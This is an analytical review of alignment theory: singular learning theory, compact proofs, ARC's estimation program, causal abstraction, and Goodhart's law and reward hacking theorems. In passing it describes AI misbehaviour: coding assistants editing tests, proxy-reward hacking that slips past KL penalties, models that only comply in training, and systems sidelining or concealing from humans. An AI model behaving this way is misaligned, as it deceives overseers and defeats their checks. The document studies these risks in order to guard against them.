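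A less familiar law concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction. In a valley where the loss at distance x from the bottom is ½hx², the curvature is h, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηh)x. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs on small images, computing each step from all the data, and found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there without training blowing up. The growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists can now closely predict the path of the weights in this regime, though why sharpness rises in realistic networks still lacks a quantitative explanation.

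The remaining evidence is that different networks often behave similarly. Image generators turn random noise into pictures, and generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Networks' internal representations also seem to become more similar as models improve, although this result depends on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues find this encouraging because behaviour shared by many systems should depend only on what those systems have in common.

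### Singular learning theory

Several solutions can fit the training data about equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, concerns which of these solutions learning favours. Simon and colleagues regard it as an attempt at the same goal with different tools.

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not adjust a single set of weights but gives every possible set a probability, which it revises as data come in. For a region of similar weight settings, the probability is higher when the free energy F is lower, where

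F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the region's best solution, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks like ε^λ, which defines λ. If d weights all matter independently, λ is d/2. But if the network f(x) = abx is learning the function x, every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly, and only moving off the curve raises the loss. So λ is ½, although two independent weights would give 1. Models in which different weight settings compute the same function are called singular, and large neural networks are an extreme case.

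The formula sets accuracy against simplicity, and the balance depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.012 and a complexity of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.010 and a complexity of 50. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

0.002n < 40 log n,

that is, until about 248,000 examples. The change is also abrupt. If one ignores the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, the odds go from 99 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 99 to 1 against it between roughly 246,000 and 251,000 examples.

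*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that this matters for alignment because developers align models mainly by shaping their training data. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so the aligned solution is probably complex. Even if the data specified the intended behaviour perfectly, so that an aligned model had the lowest possible loss, training could still favour a simpler solution that complies in most training situations. The rarer the situations in which the two solutions differ, the more data is needed before the aligned one is preferred. If such situations were half as common in the example, so that the losses differed by 0.001, the simpler solution would be preferred until about 527,000 training examples.

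Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also worry about patterns that are common in real data but unwelcome in a model. For example, a highly capable system might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and sideline people without openly contradicting them. They conclude that developers need to understand how data shape a model's internal structure, and that testing its behaviour is not enough. They support this with the history of steam engines, arguing that thermodynamics became necessary for safety as engineers raised pressures and boilers exploded. Steam is a doubtful precedent, because much of the safety work seems to have been boiler inspection. Nuclear reactors, which they also mention, suit the argument better, because physicists understood fission before anyone built a reactor.

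The argument concerns Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by gradient descent, a gap that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the correspondence between the two as a hypothesis, not a theorem. Some experiments support it. Liam Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that could be solved either with a general method or by memorising the cases seen in training. The networks first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to the more complex memorising one, as the theory would predict for growing n. Simplicity favoured the solution that generalised in that experiment, but whether it favours a good or a bad solution depends on the task. Nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned solution to the same realistic task.

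Wang and Murfet went further and tried to choose which solution a network learns by changing its training data. They trained networks to judge whether a string of brackets is correct. Two methods worked perfectly on the training data. One checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the λ of each method. When they used these calculations to adjust the data and retrained networks on it, the share of networks that learned each method shifted. They also applied the approach to a language model with 3 million weights, and could speed up or delay the formation of the circuit that completes "Inspector" with "Marlow".

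### How well singular learning theory works on language models

Nobody can calculate the true λ of a large language model. Researchers estimate it by adding noise to the weights, letting training pull them back, and averaging how much the loss rises. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked such estimates on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The more complex a solution is in Watanabe's sense, the more precisely its weights should need to be stored. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the number of distinct values a weight needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities increase during training, so some of this agreement may only reflect this shared trend. The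 estimates also depend on the procedure's settings, and Urdshals and colleagues think they probably differ from the true values.

Other work uses the theory to look for structure inside models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) measured how parts of a 14-million-weight Pythia model respond to small changes in the data, and grouped words in context by the response they produced. This yielded 510 groups that people could interpret. About half of them matched features found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler pieces. Two very different methods thus found some of the same representations in the model. The groups also stayed coherent when measured in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

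The most demanding test so far is by Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how a Pythia model with a billion weights and 144 components closes nested brackets. They first identified the circuit responsible using ordinary interpretability methods, mainly by removing components and observing the damage. If a component matters to the task, the task should constrain its weights more tightly, so its estimated λ should be higher. In the fully trained model, the rankings of components by λ and by damage were similar, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

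Ji and colleagues also found that the standard procedure for estimating λ moves each weight by several times its usual size, far outside the region where the model still makes the same predictions. They therefore repeated the measurements inside that region, at 154 points in training. There, almost the entire estimate came from the ordinary curvature of the loss, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. The next correction was typically about 0.03% of the total. Curvature did change along with how much a component mattered, but largely because both followed a trend common to the whole model.

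The theory has had one practical use on a larger model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and elaborately formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to correct this bias in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training examples would affect the bias, calculated a weighting that should reduce it, and retrained the model. When the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, the original model scored the better answer higher 42.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for the retrained model.

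The correction lowered accuracy by 14 points in cases where style had pointed to the right answer, leaving overall accuracy about the same. Among these cases, accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected that this loss came from 2,112 training examples in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal, because their method had reduced the weight of most of them. When they restored the normal weight of those examples, the loss shrank from 44 points to 13. They could trace the failure to particular data and repair most of it, which is the kind of help with a safety decision that a principle should give.

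It is less clear how much of this success is due to singular learning theory. The weights that Wang and colleagues calculated worked almost as well on models with 2 and 27 billion parameters from the same family, but improved a model from another family by only 2.8 points. The theory behind the calculation covers small changes to the data, and these changes were large, so the method's success here is an empirical finding. The sampling took about 2,000 GPU-hours. A rival method, which suppresses formatting features inside the model without retraining it, improved another reward model by 13.2 points.

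### Averages and rare behaviour

Learning mechanics mostly predicts totals and averages, such as the loss over many examples, the sharpness of the loss, and the typical size of an activation. Deciding whether a model is safe often requires knowing about events that hardly affect an average. Suppose two models are identical except on one input in a million, where one of them does something disastrous and its loss is higher by 5. Their average losses differ by 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

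Singular learning theory at least implies that training can leave such a difference uncorrected for a long time. If avoiding the disaster adds 40 to a solution's complexity, as in the earlier example, the careless solution remains favored until about 150 million examples. But this calculation requires already knowing that both solutions exist and how they differ. λ does not describe what a solution does, and Ji and colleagues note that such measurements cannot show on their own which computation has changed.

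Reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on to train models that act on their own, is a further difficulty. The free-energy formula assumes examples drawn independently from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning a model acts and receives rewards, so its behaviour determines which data it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a challenge that any such theory will have to meet.

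### The physics, biology and psychology of networks

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will not answer questions about meaning by itself. They divide the study of networks into three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies features and circuits, is the biology. The psychology covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect the biology to connect the physics to the psychology, which is the level furthest from it.

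Most questions in alignment, such as whether a model will deceive its users, belong to the psychology of networks. Answering them from learning mechanics would therefore require interpretability as an intermediate step, and Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still "largely a qualitative science". It relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical laws. They think this is natural, because meaningful categories are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs by the brightness of each pixel, which is why people train networks to do it.

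They do see ways for the physics to help. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that features correspond to directions in activation space, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a network, that only a few features are active at a time, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training might show when each assumption holds. It might also explain why a circuit forms. Simon and colleagues hope it will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology. But as with population genetics, researchers might still have to work out what each circuit does case by case.

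### Objections to a theory of deep learning

One objection is that capable people have sought such a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, so theorists have only lately had the right things to measure. They add that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Thermodynamics fits this timetable, but so did the vortex theory of atoms for its first twenty years, and it proved wrong. Having more researchers may not help if large fields are slower to adopt new central ideas.

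Critics also say that theorists understand only toy networks and that language models are far too complicated. Simon and colleagues agree that it will take a long time to work up to language models, but they point to partial theories that already help people train large models, including scaling laws, µP and some newer variants of gradient descent. This is a good answer to the charge that theory is useless. These examples all make training cheaper or more predictable, but developers can't use them to determine whether the resulting model is safe to release.

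The objection that seems hardest to answer is that people need a theory of data. A network that starts from random weights must learn language from text, so the equations of training cannot explain what it learns unless they are combined with a description of the text. Simon and colleagues reply that both theories are necessary and belong in learning mechanics. They can point to some regularities in data, such as word frequencies falling off in a similar way across many languages, but they list a theory of natural data among their open problems. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues come close to the critics' view, since their central claim is that patterns in the data determine the structures inside a model. Scaling laws would be a good test of progress. Theorists widely believe that the exponents in these laws depend mainly on structure in the data, so a working theory of data should let them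 calculate the exponents from the text before training begins.

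## Formal accounts of what explains a network's behaviour

Even with a theory of training, researchers would need to explain what a trained network does, and they have no agreed standard for when such an explanation is correct. They usually test it on a sample of inputs and judge its simplicity informally. Consolidating findings requires a stricter standard, because researchers can't establish that one general statement has replaced a hundred findings without knowing how much of the networks' behaviour it accounts for and whether it is shorter than what it explains. Several groups have proposed mathematical standards.

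### Compact proofs

One way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network, but for a realistic network the proof would be impossibly long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring understanding by how much it shortens the proof (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). On their account, an explanation is good if it leads to a short calculation on the weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy close to the true accuracy.

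Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller integer, then copies what it attends to into the output. In the list 12, 40, 7, 39, the 40 therefore gets roughly three quarters of the weight, and the model answers 40.

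Running a model on all 17 million possible lists takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues first reduced this number by using the fact that a one-layer model of this kind takes a weighted average over the numbers in the list. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that combine them. A proof based on this took 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. When they also used what they knew about how attention depends on a number's size, they needed only about 2 million operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%. The models were as accurate as before, but the proof had to allow for the largest errors that the unexplained parts of the network could cause.

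Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off across 102 ways of constructing the proof, with shorter proofs generally giving weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were stronger when the explanation fitted the model more closely. Compact proofs can therefore be used to grade rival explanations, whatever method produced them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose because they measure accuracy and simplicity directly.

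The method has since worked on a harder task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) explains how small networks learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering a set of cards. The explanation led to a guarantee near the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of the networks but not for the rest, so for those it was either wrong or incomplete. Researchers could easily have missed this if they had examined only one network.

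Larger networks are much harder because errors compound. Suppose one part of a network adds x to the score of the correct answer and another part subtracts x, where x can be anything from −5 to 5. The total is always 0, but someone who studies the two parts separately has to allow for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they approximated each of the matrices that control attention. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate.

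*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct such proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with a single dictionary of features. If each layer can magnify an error from the layer below by a factor K and adds an error δ of its own, the possible error after layer l is

ε_l = Kε_(l−1) + δ.

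With K = 3 and δ = 0.01, for example, the possible error reaches about 295 after ten layers. Much of δ comes from features that interact within the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for only about 30% of the feature contributions at a typical neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. The method gives informative guarantees for some individual layers, but its guarantees for the whole model are still vacuous.

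A compact proof also requires a formal definition of the property it guarantees. Such a definition is easy to write for "outputs the largest number", but nobody has one for "deceives a user".

### The no-coincidence principle

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what the unexplained parts of a network typically do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, is pursuing this idea. Its researchers start from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For instance, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect to find out why. A language model's correct answers to difficult questions are a coincidence of this sort, because a network with random weights would almost never produce them.

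Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. In a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of finding none would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has none, because it turns final zeros into final ones.

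According to the conjecture, every circuit with this property has a reason that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. ARC thinks the 99% version is probably true but impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics. If it turned out to be false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in this way and change its research direction.

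The conjecture concerns only whether reasons exist. Finding them could still be hopelessly slow, and people might not understand them.

### Estimating averages without sampling

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, under which every network design has an estimation procedure that does at least as well as sampling in about the same time. The procedure must work for any weights, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of them. To rule out explanations that simply state the average, the principle requires the procedure to answer questions chosen at random from a large family of questions about the network.

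The procedure must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it must not depend on untested inputs resembling tested ones. *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it cannot do so yet because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with the Liouville function, λ(i). It is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A sampler who checks m numbers at random would report

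(1/m) × (sum of the m values).

A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumptions that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number reveals nothing about its value at another. The first estimate is therefore 0. Checking a number settles its own contribution to the average but does not change the estimate for any other number, so after m checks the estimate is

(1/2³⁰) × (sum of the m values).

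With 10,000 samples, the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.01. The mechanistic estimate is always within 0.00001 of 0, and the true average is very close to 0.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on its assumptions. Mathematicians proved the first one long ago. ARC notes that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis implies only that the sum of the first N values grows hardly faster than √N, as it would for coin flips, but that is enough for this estimate. If an assumption of this kind is false, the no-coincidence principle implies there is a reason, and the estimator could use that reason as advice.

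A mechanistic estimator might improve safety by detecting dangers too rare to appear in any test. Suppose a second system labels a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find this, but estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. The calculation depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If a single hidden cause triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

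### What ARC has achieved

ARC's main result concerns networks with random weights. For example, a neuron might multiply two inputs by 3 and 4, add the results, and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. One can therefore calculate the neuron's average output, 5/√(2π) or about 1.99, without running the neuron.

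In later layers, the inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this by tracking cumulants from layer to layer. These are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure departures from the bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer events. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough error, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width.

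These methods break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve them. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes but is still limited to random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Trained networks are harder because training can create the high-order structure that cumulant tracking leaves out. In 2025, ARC did not expect cumulant tracking to work even for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained, though it reported substantial progress on that case by other means.

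Explaining a trained network would require advice about its structure, and ARC does not know how to find such advice or what form it should take. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, an ARC researcher admits that the organisation does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type" and calls continued failure to do so a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, or on defining what a model should be aligned to.

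In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the chance below 50% that finding the explanation is at most slightly harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a network means training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

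Even complete success would be an unusual kind of consolidation, because the general principle would be the procedure that uses the separate explanations. Those explanations might compress little, since ARC allows each one to be as long as the network's weights and as hard for people to read.

### Causal abstraction

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can read, typically algorithms. In 2021, Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed using causal abstraction to test such explanations. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be mapped to parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

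Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. She runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, and keeps passing such tests with other numbers, the researcher has evidence that those activations do hold S. Checking only that the network's sums are correct would not distinguish this algorithm from one that adds b and c first.

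Variables seldom correspond to single neurons, so researchers let a computer search for a suitable mapping. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the test becomes trivial if the search may use any mapping. Under fairly mild assumptions, chiefly that different inputs produce different activations, almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of almost any network. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute a + b itself, and output the result as though the network had stored it. When the researcher changes S, the mapping supplies activations that make the network produce the required output. In one of their experiments, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a grammatical task that they could not perform.

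Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones. But this assumes that networks store information in a simple way, and a failed test may mean only that the assumption is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that an explanation in interpretability always involves a theory of how the network represents things and a choice of how precise to be. Anyone proposing a principle that relies on causal abstraction should therefore state which mappings it allows.

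### Several explanations for one network

Causal abstraction has a further problem even when the mappings are restricted. Using very small networks, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network and that several circuits in it can produce the same behaviour. For example, "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of A and B is true, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two procedures always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found that both can pass tests on those steps, so the tests may not show which procedure a network follows.

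Two research groups could therefore study the same model and reach incompatible explanations that both pass the usual tests. There is a similar ambiguity with sparse autoencoders, which can find different features in the same activations. The ambiguity is sometimes harmless, because the rival explanations lead to the same predictions about everything anyone cares about. It becomes serious when their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs, where a safety principle is most needed.

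### Comparing models without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid choosing between rival explanations by asking only whether two models work in the same way, without describing how they work. If researchers could show that a large model works like a small one on some task, they would need to study only the small one.

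The test, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, starts by making variants of each model. They alter components that play no part in the task, so that a variant should still solve it in the same way. They then check whether the first model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the second model, and repeat the comparison with the roles reversed. Let s be the number of times in n rounds, with two comparisons each, that a model is closer to its own variant. Congruity is

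1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a model's own variant is always closer, s = 2n and congruity is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, s = n and congruity is 1, because the activations provide no way to tell the two models' methods apart.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks they had built by hand, so they knew which method each one used. The networks checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each method had 100 variants with different designs and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same method, averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting.

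They then tested real language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights matched one with 160 million.

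These results are promising, but the method relies on explanation more than it seems to. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which components did not matter, and for the language models they took this from the earlier circuit studies. Models in one family also share a design and, in Pythia's case, training data, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The hand-built networks are better evidence here, because their designs differed even where their methods were the same. The test measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's, so it too assumes that the relevant information has a simple form.

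### Unreadable programs

Cryptographers have a reason to think that some programs cannot be explained from their code. Most believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of equal size always give the same outputs, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a sorting program and a counting program met those conditions, no practical test, including congruity, could tell their scrambled versions apart.

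This rules out a method that works on every possible network, and a highly capable model acting to conceal something might be one of the networks where a method fails. But it does not show that ordinary training produces unreadable networks. Gradient descent is not designed to obscure how a network works, and researchers have explained some small networks in detail.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by proposing to watch the network during training. Each time training adds some structure to the weights, a second process would record it and add it to the advice for the estimator. Extracting everything a model knows from its finished weights may be infeasible, but it may be easier to record the information as it enters them. ARC hopes that explaining a model would take about as much computing as training it. Doubling the computing needed for a model would be worthwhile if it avoided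 a catastrophe. However, only developers could apply the method, since outsiders seldom have a record of training.

The record of training also shows that a short description can be useless as an explanation. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce its weights exactly. This description is tiny compared with the network, but it does not help anyone work out why AlphaZero prefers a certain move, because using it would mean repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that a good explanation might consist of a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run. A standard for consolidation would similarly have to count the work of applying a principle as well as the length of its statement.

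### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on the rarely stated assumption that people can understand the main concepts a model uses. A model may use concepts that people do not have. People could learn some of these with effort, but others might be "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. If a model relies heavily on alien concepts, no human-readable explanation of it can be both correct and reasonably complete.

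Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is an assumption about what people can understand. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence sufficiently similar to their own, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The idea resembles a result about computers, that any general-purpose machine can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that minds are universal explainers in the same sense, but they offer no argument for this. They also leave open which intelligences the principle covers and how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. They advise researchers to reconsider their direction if someone refutes even the weak form.

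ARC does not need this assumption, because it intends to give its explanations to an algorithm. Its researchers think it is unsafe to rely on people being able to understand the structures that matter for safety. But they do need to assume that a computer can find the explanations with a reasonable amount of computation, and so far they have no more proof of this than Ayonrinde and Jaburi have of their own assumption.

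Consolidation into principles that people can use requires more than explanatory optimism. For example, a model could consist of a billion mechanisms, each of which a researcher could understand in an afternoon. Explanatory optimism would then be true, but a complete account of the model would still be a list of a billion mechanisms.

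## Theorems and general arguments about alignment

Some theorists try to derive many alignment problems from a few premises about a system's training objective or about properties that any capable agent must have. They ignore the inside of the network because even a complete list of a model's mechanisms would not show which of them are dangerous.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It applies both to universities that reject their strongest applicants to appear more selective and to coding assistants that edit the tests they are supposed to pass. When an AI system scores well on a proxy but badly on the real goal, researchers call it reward hacking.

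The simplest mathematical version treats the proxy score U as the sum of the true value V and an independent error X. Suppose V and X both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, each then contributes half of any score, so an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 10 has an expected 5. These scores overstate the true value, but a higher score always means a higher expected true value.

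The result is different if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where errors above a large threshold are only about eight times as common as errors above twice that threshold. The expected true value is then about 1.0 at a score of 4, 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.1 at a score of 40, because almost every very high score comes from a very large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation helps, achieves nothing or does harm. The form depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the true value's.

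Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of these results and applied them to a common safeguard. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Suppose one in 10¹⁸ of the original model's outputs gets a score that is too high by more than a million. If training makes such outputs as common as one in 100,000, the average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, so the penalty barely increases. The rest of the model's outputs are no better than before. If the errors followed the standard bell curve, such outputs would be so rare that making them this common would produce a divergence of about 5 million.

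Developers therefore cannot use Goodhart's law alone to decide whether to optimise harder or stop early, because the answer depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find, but a chatbot that produced this text 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but they were fairly small, and the test measured scores rather than errors.

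The calculations also assume that the error is independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the essay from which their paper grew, gave the example of measuring happiness by counting smiling faces, which works until the world contains more smiling dolls than people. In another example from the same discussion, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Although the best outputs are scored without error, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the expected true value no longer grows without limit. If all outputs had errors of that size, the expected true value would keep growing, at a fifth of the rate of the score.

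Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues developed a remedy suggested in the same discussion. They replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence and proved that this limits the damage if the proxy correlates well enough with the true reward on the original model's behaviour. In the example with one output in 100,000, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million, so the penalty would prevent the change. It would also prevent the model from learning useful behaviours that the original model almost never showed, so the method suits models that are already capable before this training starts.

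### Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoided assumptions about errors by asking whether a change that improves the proxy could ever make the true reward worse. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward it earns and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

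J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy gives no point for the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this proxy is safe, since no plan with a higher proxy score leaves fewer rooms clean. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only 60% of the time, earns 0.6 points on both measures. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 for the owner, so the proxy ranks this plan lower even though it is better for the owner.

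Skalse and colleagues proved that when random policies are allowed, some change of policy will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, unless the proxy gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never rank two nearby points in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction. When an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, safe and useful proxies exist.

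This theorem covers many cases but predicts little, because it classes nearly every proxy as hackable, including those that developers use without trouble. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because it gives no credit for solving climate change, which a dishwashing robot is unlikely to do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that initially correlate with the true reward, and counts them as hackable if fully optimising them leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

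*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives Skalse's main theorem from a more general one. The paper concerns agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of their environment, so a plan can look better in the model and turn out worse in reality. As in Skalse's problem, two ways of valuing policies rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A single theory of such reversals covers both problems, which is a small-scale case of consolidation in Friedman's sense. The paper also identifies a condition missing from Skalse's theorem about finite lists of policies, and shows that this second theorem has no counterpart for world models.

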